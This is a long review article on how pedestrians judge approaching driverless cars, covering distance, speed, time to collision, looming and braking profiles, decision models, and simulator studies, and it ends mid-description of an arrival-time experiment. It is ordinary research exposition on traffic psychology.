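# How pedestrians decide to cross in front of a driverless car: distance, speed and braking style

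## The crossing situation and how it is measured

A pedestrian who wants to cross a road where no traffic light stops the cars has to judge whether an approaching car leaves enough time to cross and, if not, whether it will stop. A driverless car here means any car driven by a computer, even if a safety driver sits inside. Pedestrians judge such a car mainly by how far away it is, how fast it is going, and when and how hard it brakes. Researchers have studied how pedestrians deal with human drivers since the early 1950s, as Rasouli and Tsotsos recount in *Autonomous Vehicles that Interact with Pedestrians* (2018). Driverless cars gave this research a practical use, because engineers now have to choose how a car approaches a person at the kerb. A poor choice makes that person wait needlessly or step out too soon.

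Drivers in the United States must yield to pedestrians in most circumstances, at both marked and unmarked crosswalks, but how often they do varies considerably, according to the National Academies' *Guide to Pedestrian Analysis* (2022). *Road users rarely use explicit communication when interacting in today's traffic* (Lee, Madigan and colleagues, 2020) reports on 71 encounters between a pedestrian and an approaching vehicle at a zebra crossing in Munich, where pedestrians have priority. The vehicle slowed for the pedestrian in 73% of the encounters and stopped in 55%.

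### What the pedestrian can see

With a driverless car, pedestrians lose the chance to make eye contact with the driver. Road authorities in California, Arizona and Alberta advise pedestrians to make eye contact, and 66% of the people whom AlAdawy, Glazer and colleagues surveyed for *Eye Contact Between Pedestrians and Drivers* (2019) said they try to do so at crosswalks without lights. To test whether it is possible, the researchers photographed a car from adult eye height at six distances between 5 and 30 m and in nine kinds of light, and showed the pictures to two online groups of 180 people each. One group had to say whether anyone sat in the driver's seat, and could not tell in 71% of answers overall and 90% at 25 m. The other group had to say whether the driver was looking ahead or at the camera, and could not tell in 87% of answers overall and 91% at 15 m. When people did choose between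 these two options, they were right only 60% of the time.

From this AlAdawy and colleagues argue that pedestrians decide on the car's motion alone. At 20 mph (32 km/h), a car 30 m away is a little over three seconds from the crosswalk. They take this to be less time than pedestrians accept, so anyone who crosses ahead of the car must have decided before they could see the driver. The argument works for a car that keeps its speed but less well for one that brakes, since a pedestrian who waits for it to slow down may have several seconds at close range to look for the driver's face. Still photographs on a computer screen may also understate what a person at the kerb can see. Drivers' faces do matter to people who can see them. In *The effect of drivers' eye contact on pedestrians' perceived safety*, Onkhar and colleagues (2022) showed online participants videos of an approaching car and asked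 them to hold down a key while they felt safe to cross. More of them felt safe when the driver made eye contact.

Drivers give few other cues. *Deceleration parameters as implicit communication signals for pedestrians' crossing decisions* (Tian, Tzigieras and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes explicit from implicit signals. An explicit signal, such as a wave or a flash of the headlights, gives information without changing the sender's movement. An implicit signal is movement that other people can also read, such as slowing down. Across 701 encounters in Leeds, Athens and Munich, Lee and colleagues saw fewer than 1% of vehicles honk or flash their lights and about 4% of drivers gesture. Dey and Terken (2017), in *Pedestrian interaction with vehicles*, had already called explicit communication "rare to non-existent" after coding videos of busy traffic. The roads in the three cities mostly had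 a limit of 50 km/h, and people may well gesture more where traffic moves very slowly.

A driverless car has no driver to signal to pedestrians, but pedestrians seldom get such signals anyway and mostly rely on the car's motion. Some manufacturers and researchers add lights or text to the outside of the car to show pedestrians what it is doing. Papers call this display an external human-machine interface (eHMI). Pedestrians see this explicit signal together with the car's motion, so a study that tests the display has to control the motion.

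Pedestrians estimate a car's distance and speed by eye. The car's image grows as it approaches, an effect psychologists call looming. Rasouli and Tsotsos report that people judge a vehicle's distance better than its speed.

### The gap and the decision

The simplest measure is the distance gap, the distance in metres between the car and the crossing line at a given moment. Dividing it by the car's current speed gives the time to collision (TTC) in seconds, which some papers call time to arrival. A car 40 m away has a TTC of 4.8 s at 30 km/h and 2.4 s at 60 km/h. TTC assumes that the car keeps its current speed, so a braking car takes longer to arrive than its TTC indicates.

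Gap acceptance is the share of pedestrians who cross ahead of a car at a given distance gap or TTC. In a stream of traffic, researchers usually measure the gap between two successive vehicles, and the pedestrian lets some gaps pass before accepting one. In *Wait or cross?* (Ye, Che and colleagues, 2026), a virtual reality survey of 603 people facing a convoy of automated trucks, participants watched five gaps on average before starting to cross, and the average gap they accepted was 5.35 s.

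The critical gap is the smallest gap that a pedestrian will accept. For planning, engineers calculate it with a formula. The National Academies' version divides the length of the crosswalk by walking speed, with a default of 3.5 feet (1.07 m) per second, and adds 3 s for starting up and getting clear. Even for a single 12-foot lane, this gives 6.4 s, which is longer than the average gap people accepted in front of the trucks, so the formula predicts pedestrians' behavior poorly.

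Measuring a real person's critical gap is harder, because nobody can observe it directly. Refusing a gap of 3 s and accepting one of 6 s shows that a person's critical gap is between the two only if it stayed constant, which it probably did not. *Modeling gap acceptance behavior allowing for perceptual distortions and exogenous influences* (2025) recounts how Daganzo, in 1981, let the critical gap vary within each person as well as between people, could not estimate the model, and concluded that the problem seemed "inherently inestimable". Later researchers linked the critical gap to waiting time, road width and rain. An experiment with a single approaching car can avoid much of this difficulty, because the experimenter sets the gap and counts how many people cross.

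Researchers also record how a crossing turned out. The safety margin, or post-encroachment time, is the time between the pedestrian leaving the car's path and the car arriving there. It measures the risk the pedestrian took, and it depends on both their decision and their walking speed.

Researchers cannot directly observe when a pedestrian decides to cross. *Enhancing Safety in Automated Ports* (2026), a virtual reality study, defines waiting time as starting with the pedestrian's first intent to cross, a moment that no camera captures. In *Pedestrian and Passenger Interaction with Autonomous Vehicles*, Izquierdo, Alonso and colleagues (2024) treat the decision as a hidden state that becomes visible only after a delay, which differs between people and situations. They instead record the crossing event, defined as the video frame in which the pedestrian enters the car's lane. An early decision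 should produce an early crossing event, and road markings make the frame easy to identify.

The length of the delay is uncertain. *A Human-Like Pedestrian Model for Automated Driving Simulations* (Wang, Ebel and colleagues, 2026) uses earlier measurements to set an average of 0.35 s between a simulated pedestrian choosing a movement and starting it. A car at 30 km/h covers nearly 3 m in that time. Walking from the pavement to the lane takes additional time. People often slow down or pause at the kerb while they assess the traffic, and some start to cross, then change their minds and retreat.

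Simulators allow a finer definition of the start of a crossing, but they still record movement. Tian and colleagues counted a crossing as started once the participant had passed the pavement edge and was moving forward at more than 0.003 m per frame (about 0.36 m/s), provided they went on to get at least 1.1 m beyond the edge. The last condition excludes most false starts. Crossing initiation time is the time from first seeing the car to starting to cross. When cars come in a stream, researchers measure it from when the previous car has passed. Some experiments only ask people to press a key or signal that they would cross, which measures willingness to cross without the walking delay or the danger.

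### The arithmetic of braking

A car that brakes at a constant rate from speed v₀ to a stop over a distance D decelerates at v₀²/(2D). When it is x metres from its stopping point, its speed is v₀·√(x/D). If it stops exactly at the crossing line, x is also the distance gap, and dividing x by the speed gives a TTC of √(xD)/v₀.

Izquierdo and colleagues programmed their self-driving test car with two braking profiles, which they called gentle and aggressive. In both, the car approaches at 30 km/h (8.33 m/s) and stops at the line. In the gentle profile, it starts to brake 40 m away and needs a deceleration of about 0.87 m/s². In the aggressive profile, it starts at 20 m and needs twice that, about 1.74 m/s². The table shows both profiles from the 40 m mark.

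| Distance gap | Gentle: speed | Gentle: TTC | Gentle: time since 40 m mark | Aggressive: speed | Aggressive: TTC | Aggressive: time since 40 m mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 m | 30 km/h | 4.8 s | 0 s | 30 km/h | 4.8 s | 0 s |
| 20 m | 21 km/h | 3.4 s | 2.8 s | 30 km/h | 2.4 s | 2.4 s |
| 10 m | 15 km/h | 2.4 s | 4.8 s | 21 km/h | 1.7 s | 3.8 s |
| 5 m | 11 km/h | 1.7 s | 6.2 s | 15 km/h | 1.2 s | 4.8 s |
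| 0 m | 0 km/h | none | 9.6 s | 0 km/h | none | 7.2 s |

At any given distance, the gently braking car is slower and has a longer TTC than the aggressively braking one, which should reassure pedestrians. But it also takes 2.4 s longer to stop, so comparing crossing initiation times can mislead. A cautious person who always waits for the car to stop will start crossing 2.4 s sooner in front of the aggressively braking car, which makes late braking seem to encourage crossing more. The distance gap at which this person crosses is the same for both cars. Tian and colleagues had a related problem because their braking cars took different times to stop, depending on the starting speed. They therefore dropped crossing initiation time and used the distance between pedestrian and car at the start of the crossing.

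Distance has a weakness too, because pedestrians who start crossing when the car is at the same distance can have made their decisions at different distances. The car keeps moving between decision and movement, and how far it travels depends on how it brakes. If a pedestrian enters the lane when the car is 10 m away, having decided to cross one second earlier, the car was 14.6 m away at the time of the decision if it was braking gently and 16.8 m away if it was braking aggressively.

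TTC is harder to interpret when the car is slowing. A car braking evenly to a stop at the line takes twice its TTC to get there. With 10 m left, for example, the gentle car has a TTC of 2.4 s but takes another 4.8 s to stop. If a car stops short of the line, its TTC falls at first and then rises without limit as its speed drops to zero, even though the car is still getting closer. Two pedestrians may therefore cross at the same TTC when one car is at cruising speed and the other has almost stopped.

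The formulas also show a difficulty in designing experiments. For a given approach speed, any two of the point where braking starts, the braking rate and the stopping place determine the third. An experimenter cannot test late braking alone by starting to brake at 20 m and keeping the rate at 0.87 m/s², because the car would still be doing 21 km/h at the line. Approaching at 21 km/h would let the car stop at the line, but it would also change the approach speed. If the car stops 5 m before the line as a courtesy to the pedestrian, the rate needed for late braking rises from 1.74 to 2.3 m/s².

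Holding TTC constant does not isolate the effect of speed either. Tian and colleagues had virtual cars appear at a TTC of 3 s and at 25, 40 or 55 km/h, so the cars started about 21, 33 and 46 m away. The ones that braked at once, to stop 2.5 m short of the participant, did so at 1.32, 2.00 and 2.69 m/s². A difference in how participants responded to the slow and fast cars could therefore come from speed, distance or braking rate. Labels such as "early" and "aggressive" also mean little without the braking rates, because the hardest "early" braking in that experiment was well above the 1.74 m/s² that Izquierdo and colleagues called aggressive.

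### Kinds of study

In a simulator, people face a virtual car through a headset or in a room with projected walls. The experimenter can control the car's motion closely, but people may behave differently than they would at the same crossing in the street, a difference known as a behavioural gap. In a Wizard of Oz study, a hidden or disguised human drives a real car that researchers present as driverless. Rasouli and Tsotsos describe one driver who dressed up as a car seat and another who steered from the right while a decoy sat on the left. A self-driving test car needs no such deception, but it usually runs on a closed track or a campus with a safety driver on board. Few such experiments exist, and in 2024 Izquierdo and colleagues knew of none before their own in which a computer drove in real-world conditions and pedestrians were free to cross as they liked. Observing ordinary traffic shows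 how people behave in daily life, but the researcher cannot set the car's speed or repeat its braking, and even a trained roadside observer cannot reliably record some behaviour. Lee and colleagues planned to record eye contact but dropped it after their pilot study because they could not tell with certainty when it happened.

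## Theories of how pedestrians judge an approaching car

Theories of crossing differ on what a pedestrian responds to in the car's motion. In the simplest theories, the pedestrian applies a limit to a single quantity, crossing if the car is far enough away, if it will take long enough to arrive, or if its image is growing slowly enough. In another theory, the pedestrian tries to work out whether the car will yield. Varying the car's speed helps to distinguish these theories, because their predictions differ depending on whether the distance gap or the TTC is held constant.

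### Distance, TTC and looming

A pedestrian who follows a distance rule crosses if the car is more than a certain number of metres away, whatever its speed. At 40 m, this pedestrian treats cars at 30 and 60 km/h alike, although the faster one arrives in half the time. If an experimenter times both cars to arrive in 4.8 s, the faster one has to start 80 m away, and the pedestrian is more willing to cross in front of it than in front of the slower one. The rule is easy to apply but dangerous on fast roads.

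If pedestrians instead judge by time to collision (TTC), doubling the car's speed at 40 m should make them less willing to cross, while doubling it at a TTC of 4.8 s should change nothing. This would be the safest rule for a car that keeps its speed, because its TTC is exactly the time available to cross. However, in gap acceptance experiments, more people crossed ahead of the faster car at the same TTC. *Deconstructing Pedestrian Crossing Decision-making in Interactions with Continuous Traffic* (Tian, Markkula and colleagues, 2023) argues from this that neither TTC nor distance may properly capture the risk that pedestrians perceive.

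They propose looming instead. The visual angle θ is the angle that the car takes up in the pedestrian's view. For a car of width w at distance Z, it is 2·arctan(w/2Z). If the car approaches at speed v, the angle grows at a rate of

θ̇ = wv / (Z² + w²/4).

Beyond a few metres the term w²/4 hardly matters, so looming is roughly wv/Z², or equivalently w/(v·TTC²). It therefore rises with speed at a fixed distance and falls with speed at a fixed TTC. A car 1.95 m wide looms at about 0.010 radians per second when it is 40 m away and travelling at 30 km/h. At 60 km/h the figure is 0.020 at the same distance and 0.005 at the same TTC. A pedestrian who crosses only when looming is below a threshold will therefore be more cautious about the faster car when distance is the same, and less cautious about it when TTC is the same.

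The model turns looming into a probability of crossing because real people do not switch from crossing to waiting at one exact value. The probability is 1/(1 + e^−V), where V depends on the logarithm of θ̇. In a stream of cars, V also depends on two comparisons, because pedestrians should be reluctant to accept a gap that looks at least as threatening as one they have already refused, or no safer than the gap behind it. In the same paper, Tian and colleagues cite DeLucia's suggestion that people use visual angle and its growth mainly at long range and cues to arrival time at short range.

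A pedestrian may also judge whether the car is going to stop. To stop at the line, a car at 60 km/h has to brake four times as hard as one at 30 km/h from the same distance, and twice as hard from the same TTC. In both cases the faster car looks less likely to stop, so a pedestrian who reasons this way should be less willing to cross. In the Leeds braking experiment, Tian and colleagues found that participants tended to think a slow car was yielding, even when its speed was constant. If people infer yielding only from visible braking, speed alone should not affect their judgement.

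| Account | Faster car at the same distance gap | Faster car at the same TTC |
|---|---|---|
| Distance rule | No change | More crossing |
| TTC rule | Less crossing | No change |
| Looming threshold | Less crossing | More crossing |
| Yielding inferred from speed | Less crossing | Less crossing |
| Yielding inferred from braking | No change | No change |

Different accounts may be right at different moments. Tian and colleagues suggest that people first judge the size of the gap, and that those who do not cross right away then watch the car's speed and braking. If so, a higher speed at the same time to collision should encourage early crossings and discourage late ones. Tian and colleagues observed both effects.

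### Tau and its rate of change

Psychologists call the ratio of the visual angle to its growth rate, θ/θ̇, tau (τ). When a car of width w is far away, at distance Z and approaching at speed v, θ is about w/Z and θ̇ is about wv/Z², so τ is about Z/v, the TTC. For a car 1.95 m wide, the approximation is still within about 2% at 5 m. Tau is an attractive cue because the pedestrian could get the TTC from the image alone, without knowing the car's size, distance or speed.

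The rate at which tau changes contains information about braking. If the car brakes at a rate D, its distance shrinks by v metres per second and its speed falls by D. Differentiating Z/v gives

dτ/dt = (−v·v + Z·D)/v² = ZD/v² − 1.

At constant speed D is zero and the rate is −1, meaning that the TTC falls by one second every second. A car that brakes evenly to a stop and has x metres left to its stopping point is moving at a speed given by v² = 2Dx. If it will stop exactly at the pedestrian's line, x equals Z, so ZD/v² is ½ and the rate is −0.5. The braking rate D cancels out, which means that the value is −0.5 all the way in, whether the car brakes gently or aggressively. If the car will stop s metres short of the line, Z is x + s and the rate becomes

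dτ/dt = −0.5 + s/(2x).

The values Tian and colleagues list for their virtual cars, which stopped 2.5 m short, agree with this formula. One car braked from 55 km/h at 1.31 m/s² and another at 3.14 m/s², but the rate was −0.40 for both when each was about 15 m away.

A rate between −1 and −0.5 means the car is slowing but not enough to stop in time. At −0.5 or above, it is braking hard enough, and a rate that climbs well above −0.5 means it will stop early. The rate reaches zero when the car's remaining stopping distance equals the gap it will leave in front of the pedestrian, and from then on the TTC grows. A car stopping 2.5 m short reaches this point 5 m from the pedestrian, and one stopping 8 m short reaches it at 16 m. If the car stops exactly at the line, its TTC falls until it stops.

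Tau's rate of change can distinguish a yielding car from one that is not yielding, but not gentle braking from aggressive braking. In the two braking profiles of Izquierdo and colleagues (0.87 and 1.74 m/s²), it differs only between 40 and 20 m, where only the gentle car is braking. From 20 m onwards it is −0.5 for both. At 10 m, however, the gentle car still has the longer TTC and looms at 0.08 radians per second, compared with 0.11 for the aggressive car. A pedestrian who starts watching in the last 20 m and still responds differently to the two cars must be using another cue.

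Researchers disagree about whether people use tau at all. Tian and colleagues call it a contentious cue and do not conclude that it is the main one, although their participants recognised yielding more often as tau's rate of change rose.

### Evidence accumulation

A threshold on a momentary cue predicts whether someone will cross but gives little information about when. Evidence accumulation models predict both. They assume that noisy evidence for crossing builds up over time and that the person starts to cross when it reaches a boundary. *At the Zebra Crossing* (Giles, Markkula and colleagues, 2019) applied the idea to pedestrians, with evidence that changes as the car approaches. *Variable-Drift Diffusion Models of Pedestrian Road-Crossing Decisions* (Pekkanen, Giles and colleagues, 2021) simplified the model and fitted it more thoroughly.

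Their model first combines what the pedestrian sees into a generalised arrival time, T:

T = τ + b₁(Z/v′ − τ) + b₂(dτ/dt + 1).

The first term is the TTC. The second adjusts it for distance, using a speed v′ of 50 km/h that the pedestrian expects cars to have. The third is zero at constant speed and positive when the car brakes. T then determines the momentary evidence s, which is positive when T is above a threshold T₀ and levels off at extreme values:

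s = arctan(m(T − T₀)).

Finally, the accumulated evidence A changes as

dA/dt = −αA + s + noise,

and the pedestrian crosses when A passes a fixed boundary. The term −αA makes old evidence fade.

Pekkanen and colleagues fitted the model to an experiment in which 20 people wearing virtual reality headsets stood at a zebra crossing on a two-lane road. A car appeared at 25 or 50 km/h with a TTC of 2.3, 4.6 or 6.9 s. In six scenarios it kept its speed. In the other eight it braked immediately, at about 0.6 to 4.1 m/s², and stopped 4 or 8 m away. Participants pressed a button when they felt safe to cross, and their view then moved across the road at walking pace.

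The best fit gave b₁ = 0.75 and b₂ = 0.59. For a car at constant speed, T is then a quarter of the TTC plus three quarters of the time the car would take to cover the distance at 50 km/h. With a car 40 m away at 30 km/h, T is 3.4 s. At 60 km/h, T is 2.8 s if the distance is the same and 5.5 s if the TTC is the same, so the model predicts both speed effects in the same direction as the looming account. Pekkanen and colleagues explain the distance term differently, suggesting that people expect cars to travel at a typical speed and so overestimate the arrival time of faster ones.

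The braking term adds about 0.3 s to T for any car that will stop exactly at the line, and more for a car that will stop short. Including it improved the fit, so participants crossed sooner in front of braking cars than the change in TTC and distance could explain. Pekkanen and colleagues take this as evidence that pedestrians recognise an intention to yield, but concede that estimating the car's acceleration would be largely equivalent. A pedestrian who noticed only that the car was slowing, without inferring any intention, would produce the same data.

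The model also explains why people tend to cross in front of a yielding car either early or late. Some cross early because they find the gap large enough whether or not the car brakes. For those who wait, the TTC keeps shrinking for a while even though the car is slowing, so the evidence turns against crossing. Shortly before the car stops, the TTC rises steeply and a second group crosses.

Pekkanen and colleagues tested the model on new data from an experiment in which 40 people could walk between two virtual cars in a room with projected walls. They kept most of the fitted values, re-estimated one and added one for a car that flashed its headlights. For yielding cars that did not flash, the model's predictions of average crossing time were off by 0.44 s, about the same as the 0.47 s in the original data. The model predicted some crossings at short TTCs where almost nobody crossed, and it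 overestimated the effect of distance. Several of its parameters were strongly correlated, so their individual values are uncertain.

This uncertainty affects how much accumulation can explain. Tian and colleagues use accumulation to explain why participants were better at recognising that a car was yielding when it had braked early, although tau's rate of change was almost the same. They suggest that early braking gives people longer to gather evidence. But with the fitted α of 1.84 per second, evidence loses almost two thirds of its strength in about half a second, so several extra seconds of braking would add little. Either people remember more than this fit implies, or they are using another cue.

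Other evidence on accumulation is mixed. *Explaining human interactions on the road by large-scale integration* (Markkula and colleagues, 2023) tested combinations of psychological mechanisms on 7,200 simulator trials with 60 people. Only models with both evidence accumulation and Bayesian perception, in which the pedestrian weighs new observations against earlier estimates, reproduced the early and late peaks. *Knowing When to Move* (Bontje, van Waveren and colleagues, 2026) reports a 2025 comparison that applied the model of Pekkanen and colleagues to new data without refitting it, and found that it matched fewer conditions than a model based on a perceptual threshold.

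Researchers also disagree about the boundary, which is the amount of evidence a pedestrian needs before deciding. If pedestrians feel growing urgency, they might act on less evidence as the car gets closer. Bontje and colleagues found that such a falling boundary improved the fit in some traffic studies but not others. Theisen, Schießl and Einhäuser (2024), in *Pedestrians' road-crossing decisions*, compared several models, and the best one depended on the statistical criterion. When they estimated the boundary separately for each condition, participants needed the least evidence at intermediate TTCs, a pattern that a steadily falling boundary cannot produce. Measurements of brain activity may help choose between models. Ma, Yan and Ma (2026), in *Modelling cognitive load using drift-diffusion models in pedestrian street-crossing*, found that a distracting mental task was best described as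 weakening people's response to the evidence, and their brain recordings supported this.

### Bounded optimal decisions

Evidence accumulation models specify how a decision forms. In *Pedestrian crossing decisions can be explained by bounded optimal decision-making*, Wang, Srinivasan and colleagues (2024) start instead from what a pedestrian wants and can see, and use a computer to find the best behaviour within those limits. They tested the resulting model on the same 20 people and 280 button-press trials.

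In the model, the simulated pedestrian judges the car's distance from its angle below the horizon, with a random error of standard deviation σ. From an eye height h of 1.6 m, an angular error turns into an error in distance of

σₓ = Z·(1 − h / (Z·tan(arctan(h/Z) + σ))),

if the small sideways offset between pedestrian and car is ignored. The error grows quickly with distance. With σ at 0.1 radians, a single glimpse has an error of about 4 m for a car 10 m away and 29 m for a car 40 m away. A Kalman filter, a standard method for combining noisy measurements, merges successive glimpses into estimates of position and speed.

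Every 0.1 s the simulated pedestrian either goes or waits. Going leads to a walk at 1.31 m/s after a delay of 0.6 s on average. A collision scores −20, and a safe crossing scores

20 − 0.01t − c/τ,

where t is the time taken and c is the pedestrian's dislike of looming. The model measures looming here as 1/τ, the growth of the image relative to its size. The score always stays between −20 and 20. A reinforcement learning program, which improves by trial and error, then learns when to go so as to get the highest score.

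Wang and colleagues built four versions, with noisy vision, the looming penalty, both or neither. The version with neither crossed immediately whenever it was safe and reproduced none of the human patterns. The table shows the results for the other three.

| Effect in people | Noisy vision only | Looming penalty only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| More cross at a longer TTC | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| More cross ahead of a faster car at the same TTC | Yes, at 4.6 s | No | Yes |
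| People cross sooner ahead of a slower yielding car at a short TTC | Partly | Partly | Yes |
| People cross sooner if the yielding car stops farther away | No | Yes | Yes |

The evidence from people for some of these effects was weak in this small data set. When the car kept a constant speed, the effect of that speed on how many people crossed ahead of it fell just short of statistical significance, although at a TTC of 4.6 s speed clearly affected when they crossed. The effect of stopping distance was significant only at a TTC of 2.3 s. In that condition, a car that stopped 8 m away instead of 4 m also braked harder (4.1 instead of 3.5 m/s²) and stopped about half a second sooner, so it is impossible to tell from these data which of these differences people responded to.

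The model with both ingredients and separate values of σ and c for each participant predicted average crossing times with an error of 0.34 s. Using one pair of values for everyone raised the error to 0.36 s but reduced the free parameters from 40 to 2, which made the simpler version statistically preferable. The evidence accumulation model, with eight fitted parameters, had an error of 0.37 s on the same trials. These similar errors give little reason to prefer either account of the mechanism, particularly since Wang and colleagues also set several quantities by hand, including the rewards.

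Wang and colleagues' main theoretical claim is that pedestrians' tendency to cross ahead of faster cars at the same time to collision (TTC), which earlier researchers had called a bias, is the best response to imperfect eyesight. They admit that they cannot fully explain why, but suggest that estimates of TTC vary more for slower cars, which makes caution sensible. Yet they explain earlier crossing in front of slow yielding cars by saying that these cars are closer and therefore easier to see accurately. These explanations could both be true, since position and TTC are different estimates, but the model does not yet give a simple reason why pedestrians are more cautious with slower cars in one case and less cautious in the other. It also leaves out any response by the car to the pedestrian, which game-theoretic models include.

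### Effects that the models miss

In September 2026, Wang and colleagues, including Oulasvirta from the 2024 study, released a human-like pedestrian model that extends that study's approach to whole crossings in busy traffic. They list ten phenomena that a realistic model should reproduce, including the four effects in the table above. Pedestrians also hesitate at the kerb and accept shorter gaps after a long wait. Once in the road, they may turn back, or run or step back from danger. On roads with several lanes, they tend to cross in one go when traffic is light and lane by lane when it is dense.

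By their count, no earlier model covers more than four of the ten. The evidence accumulation model covers three, but not the earlier crossing in front of slow yielding cars, and the 2024 model covers four. Both treat crossing as a single decision to go, so they cannot represent someone who steps out and then changes their mind.

The 2026 model lets the simulated pedestrian stop, walk, run or step back, and choose again every 0.3 s. The pedestrian sees only the two nearest cars in each lane, within 70 m, and estimates their acceleration as well as their position and speed. The model rewards a quick crossing and penalises collisions, coming within 3 m of a car, and running. After training in a driving simulator, the model reproduced the direction of all ten effects. It did so without the looming penalty that the 2024 study needed to explain the effect of stopping distance, so different assumptions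 can lead to the same behaviour. Wang and colleagues did not remove parts of the model one at a time to find out which ones mattered.

The model matches human behavior mostly qualitatively. In 10,000 simulated crossings, its pedestrian reached the other side in 82.3% and collided with a car in 7.5%. Real pedestrians collide with cars far less often, but the simulator's standard pedestrian did so in 23.3% of crossings. The model does not explicitly infer a car's intentions. Its list of phenomena also omits the effect of braking early or late to stop at the same point, a choice that an engineer programming a driverless car has to make.

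## Simulator experiments on distance and speed

A faster car can make pedestrians either less or more willing to cross, depending on what the experimenter keeps the same. If two cars are at the same distance, fewer people cross ahead of the faster one, but if they have the same time to collision (TTC), more do, because the faster car is farther away. With a TTC of 3 s, a car at 25 km/h is 21 m from the crossing line and one at 55 km/h is 46 m away.

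*On the relationship between pedestrian gap acceptance and time to arrival estimates* (Petzoldt, 2014) recounts how Moore watched people at a pedestrian crossing in 1953. When a vehicle was 60 feet (18 m) away, about 75% crossed if it was travelling at 5–10 mph, but only 25% if it was travelling at 20–25 mph. Moore concluded that pedestrians mainly judge how soon a vehicle will arrive, not how far away it is. However, a faster vehicle's image also grows faster (looming), so the pedestrians could have been responding to either arrival time or looming. Separating the two requires an experiment in which cars travelling at different speeds take the same time to arrive.

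### Both effects in one experiment

Tian, Markkula and colleagues (2022) analysed such an experiment in *Explaining unsafe pedestrian road crossing behaviours using a Psychophysics-based gap acceptance model*. Sixty people aged 19 to 34 stood in a simulator in Leeds that projects a street around a 9 by 4 m walking area. Two cars drove past without slowing down at 25, 30 or 35 mph (40, 48 or 56 km/h), with the second 2, 3, 4 or 5 s behind the first. Participants could walk across the 3.5 m lane between the cars if they felt comfortable and safe doing so. The time gap between the cars is also the second car's TTC when the first has passed. The table shows how often participants crossed in 4,270 valid trials.

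| Time gap | 25 mph | 30 mph | 35 mph |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 s | 4.2% | 6.2% | 4.5% |
| 3 s | 23.6% | 26.1% | 27.7% |
| 4 s | 44.7% | 48.3% | 58.8% |
| 5 s | 69.4% | 75.4% | 82.9% |

At a given time gap of 3 s or more, more people crossed as speed rose. The table also shows the opposite effect for gaps of similar length in metres. A 3 s gap at 35 mph is 46.9 m long, and 27.7% of people crossed. A 4 s gap at 25 mph is slightly shorter, at 44.7 m, but 44.7% crossed.

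Looming nearly explains these figures, which neither distance nor TTC can explain alone. Ranking the twelve conditions by looming puts them in order of acceptance, apart from one small reversal among the 2 s gaps. A model with looming as its only predictor fitted the decisions somewhat better than a model with speed and time gap, with one fewer parameter.

In their later paper on continuous traffic, Tian and colleagues fitted the simpler looming formula to most of the same data. In their expression for the probability of crossing, 1/(1 + e^−V), they obtained

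V = −2.14·ln θ̇ − 9.95.

Doubling the speed therefore multiplies the odds of crossing by about 4.4 at the same TTC and divides them by 4.4 at the same distance. For a car 1.95 m wide, the formula gives these probabilities:

| Speed | 21 m away | 46 m away |
|---|---|---|
| 25 km/h | 7% (TTC 3.0 s) | 70% (TTC 6.6 s) |
| 55 km/h | 1% (TTC 1.4 s) | 30% (TTC 3.0 s) |

Within each column, pedestrians are less likely to cross in front of a faster car at the same distance. In the two cells with a TTC of 3.0 s, they are more likely to cross in front of the faster car. The 25 km/h row is extrapolated, since the slowest car in the experiment travelled at 40 km/h.

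Summaries of the literature can obscure this distinction. Petzoldt found that people accepted shorter time gaps in front of faster cars, but Ye and colleagues list that work among studies in which higher speeds reduced gap acceptance.

Whether pedestrians accept a gap also depends on the traffic that has already passed. In a second Leeds experiment, 60 people faced a stream of vehicles travelling at 30 mph. One sequence had three consecutive 3 s gaps, and the acceptance rate fell from 27.9% for the first to 10.5% for the second and 8.1% for the third. Tian and colleagues attribute this to pedestrians' reluctance to accept a gap no better than one they have already refused. Some of the drop may also have occurred because the boldest people had already crossed in the first gap.

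### Age and time pressure

At equal TTC, speed does not always affect young adults' crossing decisions. Lobjois and Cavallo (2007), in *Age-related differences in street-crossing decisions*, asked younger and older people to judge, without walking, whether they could cross. Under time pressure, every age group accepted shorter time gaps when the car was faster. Without time pressure, young people accepted the same time gap at all speeds, while older people accepted shorter gaps as speed rose.

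In *Elderly Pedestrians' Visual Timing Strategies in a Simulated Street-Crossing Situation*, Cavallo, Lobjois and colleagues had participants actually walk to cross a simulated street. The 78 participants, aged 20–30, 60–70 or 70–80, stood in front of three screens and could cross the 4.2 m wide street between two cars that were 1 to 7 s apart. Each person completed 30 trials.

| Average result | 40 km/h | 60 km/h |
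|---|---|---|
| Accepted time gap | 3.74 s | 3.18 s |
| Safety margin | 2.08 s | 1.51 s |
| Crossings with a margin under 1.5 s | 29.9% | 51.1% |
| Refusals where the person had time to cross safely | 25.9% | 8.5% |

Crossing took more than 4 s on average, longer than the gap people accepted. They were able to cross because they started about a second before the first car had passed them.

The effect of speed on the average accepted gap differed between age groups. Older people accepted gaps 0.72 s shorter at 60 km/h than at 40 km/h. The change among young people was not statistically significant, but it may not have been zero. If the three groups were equally large, the overall averages imply that young people's gaps shrank by about 0.24 s. The Leeds experiment had more young adults and 72 trials for each, so it was more likely to detect a small effect.

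Age made little difference to safety overall. The oldest group took half a second longer to cross than the youngest but tended to choose longer gaps, which left a similar safety margin. The longer gaps compensated less well when cars were fast. Cavallo and colleagues suggest that older people rely on distance because the image of a faraway car grows very slowly and ageing makes such slow motion harder to see. *The role of perceptual, cognitive and motor abilities in street-crossing decisions*, by Dommes and Cavallo (2011), likewise describes older pedestrians as apparently ignoring speed.

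Results also depend on whether people walk or only give a judgement. In *The effects of aging on street-crossing behavior* (2009), Lobjois and Cavallo found that young people missed fewer opportunities when they walked than when they only gave a judgement, but also made more crossings with little time to spare. Older people showed neither difference. Petzoldt cites other research that found people more cautious when they had to cross. Judgement tasks are therefore more useful for comparing speeds than for measuring how large a gap people need.

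### A distance shortcut or a misjudged arrival time

In the questionnaire reported in *Not all explicit cues help communicate* (2024), over 95% of participants rated a vehicle's speed as important to their crossing decisions, compared with 85% for the distance gap and 69% for the time gap. These answers do not explain why a higher speed would make people more willing to cross at the same TTC. People may rely on distance because it is easier to see, or they may try to judge the arrival time but think that a fast car will take longer to arrive than a slow car with the same TTC.

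Petzoldt tested the second explanation by asking the same people to make crossing decisions and estimate arrival times. In the first experiment, 53 students watched 3 s clips of a virtual car travelling at 30 or 50 km/h. The screen went blank when the car was 1 to 5 s away. In one task, students indicated whether they would have crossed at that moment, and in the other they pressed a key when they thought the car would have arrived.

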